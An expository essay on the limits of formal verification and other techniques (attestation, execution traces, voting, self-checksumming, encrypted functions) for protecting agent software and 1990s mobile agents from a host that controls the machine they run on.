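# Can Formal Verification Protect Agent Software from Its Host?

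## What a correctness proof says and what a host can do

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Agent software acts on someone's behalf, for instance by paying bills or answering messages, and it often runs on a machine that someone else, the host, controls. The host may be a cloud company or a customer with administrator rights on a laptop. The host controls the operating system and often the hardware too.

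A proof about a program cannot stop the host from changing the program or running a different one instead. Combined with trusted hardware or cryptography, a proof can let someone elsewhere detect some of those changes, and can prevent some altered runs from passing as the original. The proof's assumptions mostly determine which changes can be detected and by whom, so they are worth reading at least as carefully as the theorem.

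### The form of a verification theorem

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied to programs a method that mathematicians had first developed for geometry: start from axioms and rules of inference, and derive what must be true after a program has run from what was true before. Verification theorems still have roughly that shape:

> If the assumptions A hold, then every execution of the program P satisfies the specification S.

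For example, a payment agent might hold a signing key, a secret number it uses to mark payment orders so that a bank can check where they came from. The agent must never sign orders totaling more than 100 units in one day. It keeps the date and the total it has signed that day on disk. When a request arrives, the agent reads the clock, resets the total to zero if a new day has begun, and adds the requested amount. If the sum exceeds 100, it refuses. Otherwise it saves the new total before signing, so a crash between the two steps wastes part of the day's allowance but never causes the agent to exceed it.

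The specification S for this agent is that the amounts signed on any day add up to at most 100. The proof is by induction over requests. The saved total is never less than the sum of the amounts signed that day, and the agent never saves a total above 100, so that sum cannot exceed 100 either. Each step depends on conditions outside the program, which together form A: the disk returns the total that the agent last wrote, the clock does not jump, nothing else writes to the agent's memory, and the processor adds correctly.

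The P in a proof is a specific text, usually source code, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a C compiler that inserts a back door into the login program and inserts the code that does this into every new copy of itself, leaving no trace in any source code. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking protects a user from this. He used the compiler only as an example, and any other program that handles programs would have worked as well.

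Proofs about real systems rest on many assumptions. *Protocols to Code* (2024) reports the verification of a router for SCION, a proposed successor to today's internet routing. The proof covers the router's source code and assumes that the compiler, the runtime system, the operating system and the hardware are correct. It also assumes that the external libraries behave as specified, that the proof tools are sound, and that the model of the network and the attacker covers what real networks and attackers do. A team can reduce some of these assumptions by verifying more of the system, such as the operating system. But *Igloo* (2020), which presents a method for verifying distributed systems, states that no formal proof can remove the attacker model. *Igloo* also assumes that somebody starts each program with the right parameters, and treats checking them as a separate task. If the payment agent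 reads its limit from a configuration file, the host supplies that parameter and can replace 100 with any other number.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, sort such conditions into three kinds. Environmental assumptions concern things the people deploying the system can arrange, such as switching off a feature that the proof doesn't cover. Attack-model expectations concern what the adversary can do. Domain hypotheses concern how the world behaves, for example that hardware performs to its specification. *BP* illustrates the last kind with row-hammer, an attack in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. Most formal models assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, so row-hammer works against verified software as well as it does against any other. The proof remains valid because it is a deduction about a model,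 and the model still has the proven property.

The theorem also does not cover an altered program. Suppose the host changes the payment agent's limit to 100,000, and the altered program, P′, signs an order for 5,000 units. The proof is still valid, but it is about P, and the host ran P′, so the theorem does not apply to anything the bank sees. If the host instead leaves P alone but breaks A, for example by changing the total on disk, the theorem places no limits on what P does.

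The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. It is roughly the part of A that consists of components. "Trusted" here means that the claim depends on these components, whether or not they deserve trust. Verification removes the program's own logic from the list of things to doubt, but nothing else. On an ordinary server, that list still includes the operating system, which the host controls. Even a friendly deployment can leave some components unverified. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a verified checker for access requests, whose guarantee depends on isolation by seL4, an operating-system kernel with its own machine-checked proof. The deployed configuration also contains unverified start-up code, device drivers and platform code.

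The same caution applies when the proof is about tampering. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (2026) formalises its threat model in the proof assistant Lean and proves four results about it. The model assumes rather than proves how an operating system or processor behaves at each privilege level. The paper describes its listings and measurements as evidence and "not proofs".

### What the host controls

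*VET Your Agent* (2025), a paper on AI agents, treats the host as its primary adversary and assumes the host can replace models, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, and disclose results selectively. A host that also controls the memory and disk can do somewhat more. The wider list below shows where each power affects the payment agent.

| Power of the host | Weak point in the payment agent |
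|---|---|
| Replace the code | The comparison with 100 |
| Alter memory during a run | The running total |
| Choose the inputs | The clock, and the payment requests |
| Restore old state | The total saved on disk |
| Copy or rerun the program | The assumption that only one agent signs |
| Withhold outputs | Signed orders on their way to the bank |
| Read secrets | The signing key |

Most people think of tampering as replacing code or altering memory. The other rows need a little more explanation because several describe things the host can do without changing P.

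A host can give a program old state, and encryption doesn't help much because an old encrypted record is still valid. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes a token, similar to the payment agent, that issues one-time passwords from a counter. The token runs in an enclave, which the processor isolates from the host's operating system, and saves its counter, encrypted and authenticated, in a file system on the host's side. When the host presents the record for counter 0 a second time, the token accepts it and issues the same password again instead of the password for counter 1. The token lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read back is the latest version written. The repair stores the counter's version number in a block of storage that the hardware protects against replay.

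Copying and rerunning the agent cause a different problem, because a correctness theorem usually covers each execution separately. Two copies of the payment agent can each satisfy S while the bank receives orders for more than 100 units in total, because S limits what one agent signs, but the bank needs a limit on everything signed with the key. The host can exploit this gap in the specification. Rerunning also lets the host keep the result it prefers and discard the others.

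Dongol's paper describes a case of rerunning from Secret Network, a blockchain whose smart contracts run inside enclaves. Earlier researchers had found that a host could run a confidential transfer as a simulation, which commits nothing, and learn from the outcome whether the sender's balance covered a secret amount. The enclave could not distinguish a simulated run from a committed one. Dongol tested this step against three formal criteria. One requires that the system leak nothing that a reference version, with every function inside the enclave, would not leak. Another requires that the host be unable to cause any sequence of trusted inputs and effects that it could not cause in the reference version. The attack violates neither. Only the strictest criterion rules it out, because it requires the same runs of the reference version to reproduce the leak together with its effects. A system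 can therefore have two machine-checked security properties and still be open to a published attack. Secret Network fixed the problem by releasing the outcome only against a proof that the transaction had been published.

A host can do as much harm by choosing a program's inputs as by altering its code. Dongol's example is a sample program for secure web connections that ran in an enclave and gave the host a raw memory address for each session. The program later accepted any address inside the enclave that the host gave back. A host could return the address of a buffer it had filled itself, and the program, running exactly as written, would then encrypt the user's data under a key the host had chosen.

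The easiest thing for a host to do is withhold the agent's outputs. This doesn't violate S, because an agent that never runs signs nothing and so stays within the limit of 100 a day. Computer scientists call "at most 100 a day" a safety property, because it forbids certain events, and "the order eventually reaches the bank" a liveness property, because it requires an event to happen. A host that can cut the agent's power can always prevent that event.

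Of the host capabilities in the table, reading secrets is the worst for this agent, because a host that has the key can write payment orders itself without using P or P′.

The theorem can largely include the host, as it does in Dongol. In those proofs, which the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks, the attacker decides what every function outside the enclave returns, changes untrusted memory between any two reads, calls back into the enclave while an outside function is still running, and picks the order and arguments of commands. The conclusions about the repaired programs hold for every such host. But the proofs must still limit what the host can do. They take as given the code inside the enclave, its trusted channels and the meaning of the C language, and they leave out side channels, timing and availability. If the host could also rewrite the enclave, no useful S would be provable.

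### Prevention, detection and unforgeability

Talk of "protecting" software from its host tends to run together several different achievements, and they fail in different ways.

Prevention means that the change cannot happen. If the processor blocks the operating system from writing to the agent's memory, the running total stays as it was and nobody has to detect tampering. Software alone can't do this against a host that controls the processor, because the host can skip any instruction that would block the write.

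Detection means that the change can happen, but somebody finds out. It matters who finds out and when. If an agent finds that the checksum of its own code is wrong and shuts down, it has detected the change in time, provided the host has not tampered with the checksum routine. A bank may discover only at the end of the month, after paying, that two orders carry the same serial number.

*Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F* (2023) presents a formally verified way to turn a verified program's assumptions about the code around it into runtime checks. This is useful because verified programs are routinely linked with unverified libraries that break those assumptions. A library has to follow the rules of the programming language, but a host runs the checks itself and can change their results.

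Unforgeability means that an altered run cannot produce the evidence that the original would have produced. The host can still run P′, but the bank won't accept its output. This is often the most useful property for an agent whose effects occur outside the host, since a payment order that no bank honours does little damage. It requires something that P has and P′ lacks. The signing key would meet this requirement if the host couldn't read it. Once the host has the key, the bank has no way to tell whether an order came from P or P′.

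The password token's saved counter is an example of the reverse case. It was unforgeable, in that the host could not have made up a valid record, but the host had kept an old one and could use that instead.

### The emulation argument

According to an old argument, the agent can't reliably detect a dishonest machine by inspecting its surroundings, so it can't reliably refuse to work on one before it signs anything.

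A program gets all its information about its machine from that machine. When an instruction reads the clock, a memory cell or a processor register, the machine returns the value. If *s*ₜ is the program's state after *t* steps and *o*ₜ is the value the machine returns at that point, the next state is *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ), where the program's text determines *f*. Suppose the host runs the same program on a simulated machine that returns, at every step, exactly what an honest machine would have returned. Both runs start in the same state and receive the same first value, so they reach the same second state, and by induction they agree at every later step. Any test the program performs on its surroundings is a function of its state, so a test that passes on an honest machine also passes on the simulated one, and the host can then do what it likes with the program's result.

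*On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025) states this as a theorem about hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. If a hypervisor preserved all observable behaviour and added no delay or other overhead, no program inside it could detect it by any measurement or timing test. A second theorem says that no such hypervisor can exist on a machine with finite resources. This theorem only rules out zero overhead relative to the machine the hypervisor runs on, and a host can use a faster machine with more memory than the one it pretends to have. In *On the impossibility of detecting Virtual Machine monitors*, Gueron and Seifert (2009) use computability theory to prove that, under a classical model of virtual machines, whether a program is running virtually or natively is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gets the answer right in every case. Their result leaves open whether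 a test can detect the particular virtual machines that people use.

Software can often detect that it is running on a hypervisor. *Compatibility is Not Transparency*, by Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, argues that a convincing simulation is out of reach in practice. One of their programs measures the size of the processor's cache of address translations, then measures it again while executing operations that trigger the hypervisor. The second figure is smaller because the hypervisor uses some of the same cache entries. Another test races two threads, one running instructions that do nothing and the other running an instruction that a hypervisor must intercept, and compares their counts. The host can't hide the result by falsifying the clock, because the program never reads one. To avoid detection, the host would have to simulate caches, devices and the relative speed of everything, cycle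 by cycle. Garfinkel and colleagues estimate that this would take about 25,000 times the normal running time, compared with about 10 times for emulators that reproduce only the logic. A program can also use nearly any message from outside as a clock, which would reveal such a slow simulation.

So the argument holds only if the host can faithfully simulate everything the program tests and control every source of time the program can reach. A patient host can do both if the program is isolated, but might not be able to if the program constantly communicates with the network.

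But this offers an agent little reassurance. Garfinkel and colleagues consider a hypervisor that hides passively. They exclude one that edits the program to disable its tests, reasoning that it would have to know the tests in advance. A verified agent's host usually does know them, because it holds the code. It can skip the elaborate simulation and patch the one instruction that acts on the tests' result.

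If a remote party judges the result, the host can no longer use that shortcut, and only speed distinguishes an honest machine from a dishonest one. Genuinity, which Kennell and Jamieson proposed in 2003, required the machine being tested to compute a checksum over its own kernel and over side effects in the processor before a deadline. Any machine could in principle compute the right answer by simulation. In the designers' own example, the genuine computer, a 133 MHz Pentium, took 7.93 seconds and an idealised simulator on a much faster Pentium 4 took 10.72, a safety margin of 35 per cent. Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004), in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*, found an attack that fits within that margin. They worked from a reconstruction of the system because the designers would not release their code. They also point out that passing the test does little good if the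 host can then read the resulting session key off the system bus, and they conclude that practical remote authentication of software needs trusted hardware.

Trusted hardware adds a value that the simulation can't produce. Suppose a chip holds a key that the host can't extract, and a remote bank sends a random number for the chip to sign. Even if the host knows the chip's entire design and has as much computing power as is physically available, it can't compute the signature without the key. The induction therefore fails, because it required the simulated machine to return every value that the honest one would return.

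This works only if the key stays in the chip, and even then the host can forward the bank's number to the real chip and return the result. If the chip signs whatever it receives, P′ can use it just as well as P can. The hardware therefore has to identify which program is making the request. In remote attestation, it signs a report that includes a hash of the code it has loaded, so a report made for P′ identifies P′. Verifiable computation achieves a related effect with a mathematical proof that a given output came from running P on a given input.

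In either case, the bank benefits. The payment agent still can't tell whether it is running on a real machine, because on a simulated one the host also carries out the agent's comparison of signatures. Attestation also changes the trusted computing base more than it shrinks it, removing the operating system but adding the chip, its maker and whoever vouches for the chip's key. The day's total is still stored on the host's disk.

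## Mobile agents on untrusted machines in the 1990s

A mobile agent is a program that moves from one computer to another while it runs and takes its data with it. Companies and universities built several mobile agent systems in the 1990s, including D'Agents at Dartmouth College. According to *D'Agents* (Gray, Kotz and colleagues, 1998), an agent moves by calling a single function. The system captures the agent's complete state, including its place in the code, and sends it to a server on the destination machine. That server starts an interpreter to execute the agent's code and resumes the agent where it left off.

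An agent that had to search a large database could travel to it and bring home only the results. Someone with a laptop and a poor connection could send an agent out, disconnect, and collect the answer later. But an owner who sent an agent away lost the guarantees that ordinary client software has because it runs on its user's own computer. Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán, in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, point out that these guarantees are so basic that people hardly ever think of them, for instance that the machine executes the code correctly and at most once, and has a reasonably reliable clock. Most of the assumptions in A, which an owner could arrange personally at home, now depend on a stranger.

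Researchers noticed the danger from malicious agents before the danger from malicious hosts. Yee (1997) remarked in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* that most of them were working on protecting the server from such agents. Telescript, the first commercial mobile-agent system, limited an agent's resource use with counters that the agent carried. This made sense only under Telescript's assumption, noted by Gray and colleagues, that every machine was trustworthy.

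### An agent that shops for flights

*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) illustrates the problem with an agent that buys air travel. A customer sends the agent to one airline's server, where it looks up fares and stores them. It then moves to a competitor's server, looks up fares, compares the two sets, and goes to the airline with the better fare to reserve seats. Each airline can be expected to give accurate information about its own flights, since it wants the sale, but neither has any reason to protect the other's information.

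Suppose the first airline asks $300 and the second $340. When the agent arrives at the second airline, the $300 is stored in that airline's memory, and the airline can change it to $400. Or it can move the agent's program counter, which marks the next instruction, to the branch that books with the second airline. If the first airline expects to lose the sale, it can change the number of seats requested from two to 100 before the agent leaves. The agent then fills the competitor's cheap flight, and later customers have to come back to the first airline.

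Gray and colleagues add that a seller can keep the agent on its own machine, pretend to be each of the other sellers in turn, and report higher prices than its own. The seller must recognise the agent to do this, but Gray and colleagues expected many people to buy the same ready-made agents, which sellers would soon learn to fool.

Farmer and colleagues recommend that the agent make its critical decisions on a neutral host, such as the customer's own machine or a travel agency's, and that its author cryptographically sign the parts that never change. This advice is sound, but it weakens the case for using a mobile agent, because the safest version keeps everything sensitive on the home machine and sends out only queries, as an ordinary client does.

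### What Farmer, Guttman and Swarup thought possible

The same paper sorts security goals into those that seem impossible, those that existing techniques already meet, and those that need new research. It assumes that competitors or adversaries own many of the hosts, and under that assumption most of what an agent's owner would want from a host seems impossible.

An agent's owner can't find out whether the host's interpreter is genuine. The host is unlikely to let a stranger inspect its memory, and it can tamper with any checking program that runs on its machine. Test agents with known answers don't help much, because whoever altered the interpreter probably made it misbehave only in odd but important cases. The owner also can't make the host run the agent correctly, run it to completion or send it on to the right place, because the agent is passive data until the host does something with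 it.

An agent also can't keep secrets from its host, which has to read the code in order to run it, along with any data the code uses there. An agent therefore can't carry a usable key through untrusted machines. Nobody can reliably distinguish an agent without a key from its clone, because the signed parts of both are identical and a host may have tampered with the rest. For this reason the airline agent only reserves seats, and the customer pays separately from home. The payment agent in the previous section, which carries its signing key onto the host's machine, is the sort of design they warn against.

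These claims are argued rather than proved, and at least one seems too strong. Farmer and colleagues say there is normally no way to check whether a host ran an agent faithfully, because an owner who knew the result in advance wouldn't have needed to send the agent. But an owner who couldn't have known the fares in advance can still check the agent's comparison once the fares are on record. Farmer and colleagues also allow an exception in a footnote, saying that some assurance about the host's hardware and operating system makes it possible to ensure that a valid version of a program is running.

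The goals they considered easy mostly involve code or data that stays fixed or that nobody has to read along the way. An agent's author can sign its code so that an honest host will notice any alteration. Two cooperating hosts can encrypt an agent in transit. Data that the agent won't need again until it gets home can travel encrypted under the owner's public key. The goals they thought needed research included safer programming languages, privileges that vary with the agent's state, and a way for a host to tell whether an arriving agent is in a harmful state.

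Gray and colleagues at Dartmouth wrote that it is impossible without hardware support to limit what a machine does with an agent running on it. They thought it extremely unlikely that every server would have tamper-resistant hardware in the near future, and they expected social and legal pressure always to be part of the solution. Wilhelm and colleagues agreed that hardware was needed and designed a sealed computer that generates its own private key, which even its physical owner never learns. Service providers would buy these machines and run visiting agents inside them, and the agents' owners would have to trust the manufacturer.

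### Proof-carrying code

Formal verification entered this field as a way to protect the host. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code in October 1996, the same month as the airline paper. Necula and Lee wanted an operating-system kernel to run an untrusted supplier's code inside the kernel at full speed, without checking each memory access as it happened. In their method, the supplier attaches a proof that the code is safe, and the kernel checks the proof once before running the code.

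In one of their examples, a kernel keeps a table with a two-word entry for each user. The first word is a tag, and the second, eight bytes later, holds data. The user may read both words but may write the data only if the tag isn't zero. The user supplies a seven-instruction program that adds one to the data when writing is allowed, and the kernel starts the program with the address *a* of the user's entry.

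The host first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains the rules that proofs may use, a procedure for turning any program into a logical formula, and a precondition that the host promises to make true before it starts the code. Here the precondition is that *a* is a valid machine address, the words at *a* and *a* + 8 are readable, and the word at *a* + 8 is writable if the tag isn't zero.

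Next comes the verification condition, a formula which, if it holds when the program starts, guarantees that the program never breaks the policy. The procedure computes it backwards from the last instruction. An instruction that reads memory adds the requirement that its address be readable, and one that writes adds the requirement that its address be writable. At a branch, each path's requirements apply only if the program takes that path. Arithmetic instructions add no requirements, but the procedure substitutes the result of the calculation wherever later requirements mention it. For the seven instructions, this comes to:

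> readable(*a* + 8) and readable(*a* + 8 − 8) and (if tag ≠ 0, then writable(*a* + 8))

The supplier then has to prove that the precondition implies this formula for every value of *a* and every content of memory. The precondition already contains two of the formula's three parts. The middle part arises because the program reaches the tag indirectly, and proving it requires the rule that *a* + 8 − 8 = *a*, which holds in 64-bit arithmetic only if *a* is a valid register value. The supplier packages the proof with the machine code.

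When the package arrives, the host recomputes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves that formula. If so, it runs the code without further checks. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding one is hard. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds on this example. They also tested four packet filters, small programs that select which network packets an application receives. Checking each proof took about 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, and the filters ran about ten times as fast as standard interpreted ones.

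Proof-carrying code gives the host a strong guarantee but gives the agent none. The host writes the specification and supplies the main assumption, the precondition, which nobody checks. Necula's textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code*, which describes the method in terms of a host and an agent, says the policy can list what the agent may assume about its surroundings. This list is useful to an agent's author if the host is honest, but the agent cannot enforce it.

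If the airline agent arrived with a proof of this kind, the second airline could check it, find that the agent touches only permitted memory, and then run a different program that always books with the second airline. It could do the same even if the proof showed that the agent always picks the lowest fare. Necula and Lee call their method tamper-proof in the sense that altered code passes the check only if it still satisfies the host's policy. An agent altered to reserve 100 seats instead of two could satisfy a memory-safety policy.

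### State appraisal and execution traces

Since software couldn't prevent tampering, researchers looked for ways to detect it on the next honest machine, or back home.

Farmer and colleagues proposed state appraisal, which mainly protects the next host an agent visits. They describe an agent that leaves a trusted machine, lists the processes running on an untrusted one and returns with the list. The agent stores the addresses of both machines as variables. If the untrusted host swaps the two addresses, resets the program counter and sends the agent back, the agent lists the processes on the trusted machine and delivers the list to the attacker. The attack leaves the agent's code and signature intact. To guard against it, the agent's author writes a function that tests whether the agent's state makes sense, and signs the function along with the code. Each host runs the function before starting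 the agent.

For the airline agent, such a function could reject an order for 100 seats if the signed part of the agent lists two travelers. It couldn't reject a change from $300 to $400, because $400 is a possible fare. Gray and colleagues describe a similar routine and say it can find obvious inconsistencies but not every malicious change. To protect the fare, they would have the first airline sign its offer. The second airline then couldn't change the $300 without invalidating the signature, but it could still delete the offer, so they suggest that the agent also carry a tamper-proof record of where it has been. All of these checks work only if someone honest carries them out.

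Execution traces can catch changes that look plausible. Vigna (1997) introduced the idea in a workshop paper, *Protecting Mobile Agents through Tracing*. A fuller version, *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents*, claims to detect attacks on an agent's code, state and flow of execution. Each host records the steps the agent took and the values it received from outside, then signs a hash of the record so that it can't swap in a different one later. A suspicious owner can request the record and rerun the agent from the state in which it arrived, using the recorded values. As in the emulation argument, identical inputs must lead to identical states, so a mismatch shows that the agent was not run faithfully.

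Suppose the first airline signed the agent's state, including the $300, as the agent left. If the second airline changes the $300 to $400, the agent books with the second airline, but a rerun from the signed state books with the first. The owner can prove this to others because both airlines signed what they sent. A matching rerun also helps anyone who has verified the agent, because it shows that P produces this result from these inputs. A theorem about P therefore applies to the result, provided the rest of A holds.

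But a rerun can't show that the inputs were true, so a host that makes up a value and uses it consistently will pass the check. This hardly matters when an airline quotes its own fares, which it can set as it likes, but it matters a lot when a host passes on other sellers' fares. The rerun also takes about as much computing as the original run, and the owner may not ask for it until after the agent has booked the wrong flight.

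*A protocol to detect malicious hosts attacks by using reference states* (1999) proposes that each host, trusted or not, always check the previous host's run of the agent immediately. This can stop a corrupted agent from going further, unless the two hosts are working together. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* applies auditing to networks of machines that pool their computing power. It reports a Java system that catches, with high probability, a host that claims to have done work it didn't do.

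### Voting among several hosts

An agent's owner can also send copies of it to several hosts and accept the answer that most of them return. Suppose three separately owned travel sites each list the same two fares, $300 on one airline and $340 on another. The owner sends a copy of the agent to each site and compares the answers on their own machine.

| Case | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Majority |
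|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 3 dishonest | First, $300 | First, $300 | Second, $340 | First, $300 |
| Sites 2 and 3 colluding | First, $300 | Second, $340 | Second, $340 | Second, $340 |

If one of the three sites is dishonest, the vote still gives the right answer and shows which site disagreed. If that site sends nothing, the two matching answers are still a majority, so voting also helps against a host that refuses to run the agent, whereas traces and state appraisal can't make up for a missing answer.

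If two of the three sites collude, the wrong answer wins the vote. The owner again sees two matching answers and one that differs, but this time the differing answer comes from the honest site. The owner might find it suspicious that the losing fare is lower, but a single dishonest site could also have invented a low fare that no airline would honour. If the two dishonest sites had given different wrong answers, there would have been no majority, and the owner would at least have known that something was wrong. In general, a majority vote among *n* hosts can withstand *f* dishonest ones if *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

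How much the extra copies help depends on whether the hosts are independent. If each of three sites is dishonest with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are dishonest is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. If one company runs all three, the chance is still 10 per cent, so the extra copies add no protection. Gray and colleagues therefore insist that no single organisation control all the copies of a service.

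*Cryptographic Support for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing* (Minsky, van Renesse and colleagues, 1996) extended voting to agents that make several stops. If three copies travel separately and vote only at the end, one bad host at the first stop and another at the second can corrupt two different copies, giving corrupted copies a majority. In the paper's scheme, every host at one stop sends its result to every host at the next, and each receiving host starts from the majority value. This removes errors from the previous stop, provided a majority of the hosts at each stop are honest. The agent's work at each stop must also be deterministic, or honest hosts might disagree.

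Minsky and colleagues found that voting wasn't enough by itself. Two dishonest hosts that the agents never visited could claim to be the last stop and send the final recipient a majority of fakes. The recipient needs a way to recognise genuine voters, but an agent can't simply carry a password, because the first dishonest host would steal it. The group therefore split a secret into fragments. With three copies of the agent, any two fragments reveal the secret and one alone reveals nothing. If the same fragments travel the whole way, one dishonest host before a vote and another after it could steal different fragments and recover the secret, so the hosts have to divide it afresh at every vote. In the simplest version, this triples the size of the messages at each stop. The group developed two other protocols that avoid this growth.

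The table assumes that the owner counts the votes. Without an outside counter, the hosts must agree among themselves, which is harder. According to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, a group with *m* faulty machines can do this only if it has at least 3*m* + 1 members, so tolerating one dishonest host takes four machines rather than three. This requirement disappears if faulty machines can't misreport what others told them, a condition that cryptography can approximate in practice.

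Voting also has practical drawbacks. Gray and colleagues point out that several equivalent copies of each service have to exist, possibly with different interfaces, and that agents which pay for services will pay several times. If three copies of the airline agent each reserve seats, they will reserve three sets, so the vote has to come before the booking. Gray and colleagues still expected many agents to use replication, because they saw it as the only way to deal with services that give out hard-to-detect false information. D'Agents itself did not yet include any of these protections in 1998.

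Voting also exposes the agent's code and data to three hosts instead of one, and neither traces nor state appraisal hides anything from the host that runs the agent. For secrecy without special hardware, Gray and colleagues looked to programs that run in encrypted form, an idea they called promising but still theoretical or unproven.

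## Programs that check or hide themselves without special hardware

Voting and tracing depend on honest machines elsewhere. Software vendors often can't rely on such machines, because a game or music player runs on the customer's computer and may never contact another one. Vendors therefore build checks into the program itself. The payment agent could do the same by hashing its own code before each signature and signing only if the hash had not changed.

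### Code that hashes itself

A single check doesn't help much because the host can delete it, so stronger designs use a network of checks. Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, describe programs with hundreds of small routines hidden in the ordinary code. Each routine computes a checksum over a stretch of code that may include other routines. The program uses the checksums in its normal work, so a wrong value may cause a puzzling failure much later. To change one instruction safely, the host has to disable almost all the routines at once.

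Wurster and colleagues found an attack that leaves every routine untouched. A checksum covers the bytes a program gets when it reads a memory address as data, but the program's behaviour depends on the bytes the processor fetches from that address as instructions. Self-checking therefore assumes that the two are the same, and a host that controls the operating system can make them differ.

Programs use virtual addresses, which the operating system maps to places in physical memory. Many processors keep one cache of these mappings for instructions and another for data, and on the UltraSparc the operating system fills both. Wurster and colleagues changed a Linux kernel so that an instruction fetch from a given address went to one page of memory, which held altered code, while a data read from the same address went to the next page, which held the original. On such a machine, the payment agent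 would execute a comparison with 100,000, but its checksum routines would read a comparison with 100, so all the checksums would come out right no matter how many there were.

The attack needed six extra machine instructions, which ran only when the data cache lacked a mapping, so the altered program ran at practically full speed. The host doesn't have to find or understand the checks, and the same modified kernel works against every self-hashing program. Wurster and colleagues got the same effect on x86 processors with a different method. *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005) extended the attack to most general-purpose processors, including PowerPC, AMD64 and ARM.

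This is a version of the emulation argument with less overhead, because the host fakes only the answers to data reads and lets the real processor do everything else. Formальy verifying the checksum routines wouldn't help, because *D*(*x*) = *I*(*x*) is one of the assumptions in A.

Checks that don't read code as data avoid the attack. For example, a program can test intermediate results of its calculations, or keep moving and re-encrypting its code as it runs. Wurster and colleagues thought that such methods resist the attack, but that they are typically either slow or hard to add to existing programs.

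### Checksums against a deadline

SWATT, which Seshadri, Perrig, van Doorn and Khosla designed in 2004 for small embedded devices, relies on an outside verifier that times a checksum, as Genuinity did. The verifier sends the device a random number, which the device uses to generate a long pseudo-random sequence of memory addresses. The device reads the byte at each address and mixes it into a running checksum. The verifier has the expected memory contents, so it can compute the correct checksum itself.

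If the memory has *N* bytes and the device makes *M* reads, the chance that they all miss one particular altered byte is (1 − 1/*N*)^*M*, or about e^(−*M*/*N*). For 16,384 bytes and ten times as many reads, that is about 1 in 22,000. A compromised device can keep the original byte somewhere else and substitute it when needed, but then it has to compare every address with the altered one before reading. If the normal loop takes 20 processor cycles per read and the comparison adds two, the compromised device takes 10 per cent longer, or about 225 milliseconds instead of 205 on a 16 MHz chip.

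The difference reveals tampering only under strict conditions. The verifier has to know the exact hardware, since a chip that ran 10 per cent faster would hide the extra work. The unmodified loop has to be the fastest possible, which is difficult to prove because a cleverer programmer might save those two cycles elsewhere. The device must not be able to get help during the test, such as by passing the challenge to a faster computer. The connection also has to be steady enough for the verifier to detect the delay, and the verifier has to be sure which device it is connected to, so a cable works best.

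Someone worried about malware on their own device can often meet these conditions, but the payment agent's owner can't, because the adversary chose the hardware, may own other computers and is at the other end of an internet connection.

Pioneer, from 2005, applied the same idea to ordinary PCs. Its checksum also covers the addresses from which the routine executes and reads, so a copy running somewhere else gives the wrong answer. Jakobsson (2018) argues in *Secure Remote Attestation* that this doesn't stop the redirection attack, in which the addresses look right. Pioneer's routine fits in the processor's smallest and fastest cache, so the host can load the altered code there before timing starts and lose no time during the test.

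Jakobsson's remedy is a checksum routine that fills the much larger second-level cache, so any altered copy pushes part of the routine out into slower memory. He estimates that about 4,000 of the resulting stalls, each lasting 500 cycles or more, would delay a 3.4 GHz processor by half a millisecond, about twice the typical variation in delay on a local network. Even on his figures, the margin would disappear on most internet connections. Jakobsson also had a patent pending on the method, so he had an interest in its success.

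Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) attacked SWATT and a family of related schemes called ICE. They also presented two attacks on software-based attestation in general. One uses a rootkit (malware that hides itself) that works by chaining together fragments of the legitimate code already in memory. The other compresses the legitimate code to make room for malicious code, which undermines schemes that rely on leaving no free space. The researchers carried out all their attacks on commercially available sensors and argued that SWATT and ICE would be difficult to fix. Perrig and van Doorn, two of SWATT's designers, published a refutation in 2010.

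Researchers have also used formal methods to find problems in software-based attestation. Li, Hu and colleagues, in *Practical Analysis Framework for Software-based Attestation Scheme*, modelled SWATT and two later schemes, SCUBA and VIPER, and reported four previously unreported potential vulnerabilities. Work on the approach has continued for embedded devices, where the verifier is most likely to know the hardware. Surminski, for example, presents RealSWATT as the first software-based scheme for embedded systems that have to meet real-time deadlines.

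### Functions the host can't read

A host that can't understand an agent will have trouble working out which change to the agent would benefit the host. In 1998, Sander and Tschudin disputed the common belief, which Farmer and colleagues shared, that an agent can't keep secrets from the host that runs it. They proposed that the agent's owner encrypt a secret function *f* and send the host a program that computes with the encrypted version. The host runs this program on its own input *x* and gets an encryption of *f*(*x*), which only the owner can decrypt.

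Sander and Tschudin showed how to do this for polynomials, using homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If E(*a*) denotes an encryption of *a*, and E(*a*) × E(*b*) is an encryption of *a* + *b*, then raising E(*a*) to the power *k* gives an encryption of *ka*.

For example, a traveler might want an agent to score flights as 2 × price + 50 × hours, where lower is better, without letting airlines learn how much an hour saved is worth. The agent carries only the encrypted weights, E(2) and E(50). For a $340 flight that takes six hours, the airline computes E(2)³⁴⁰ × E(50)⁶ = E(980) and returns the result. The airline can see that the score combines price and hours, but it learns neither the weights nor the score.

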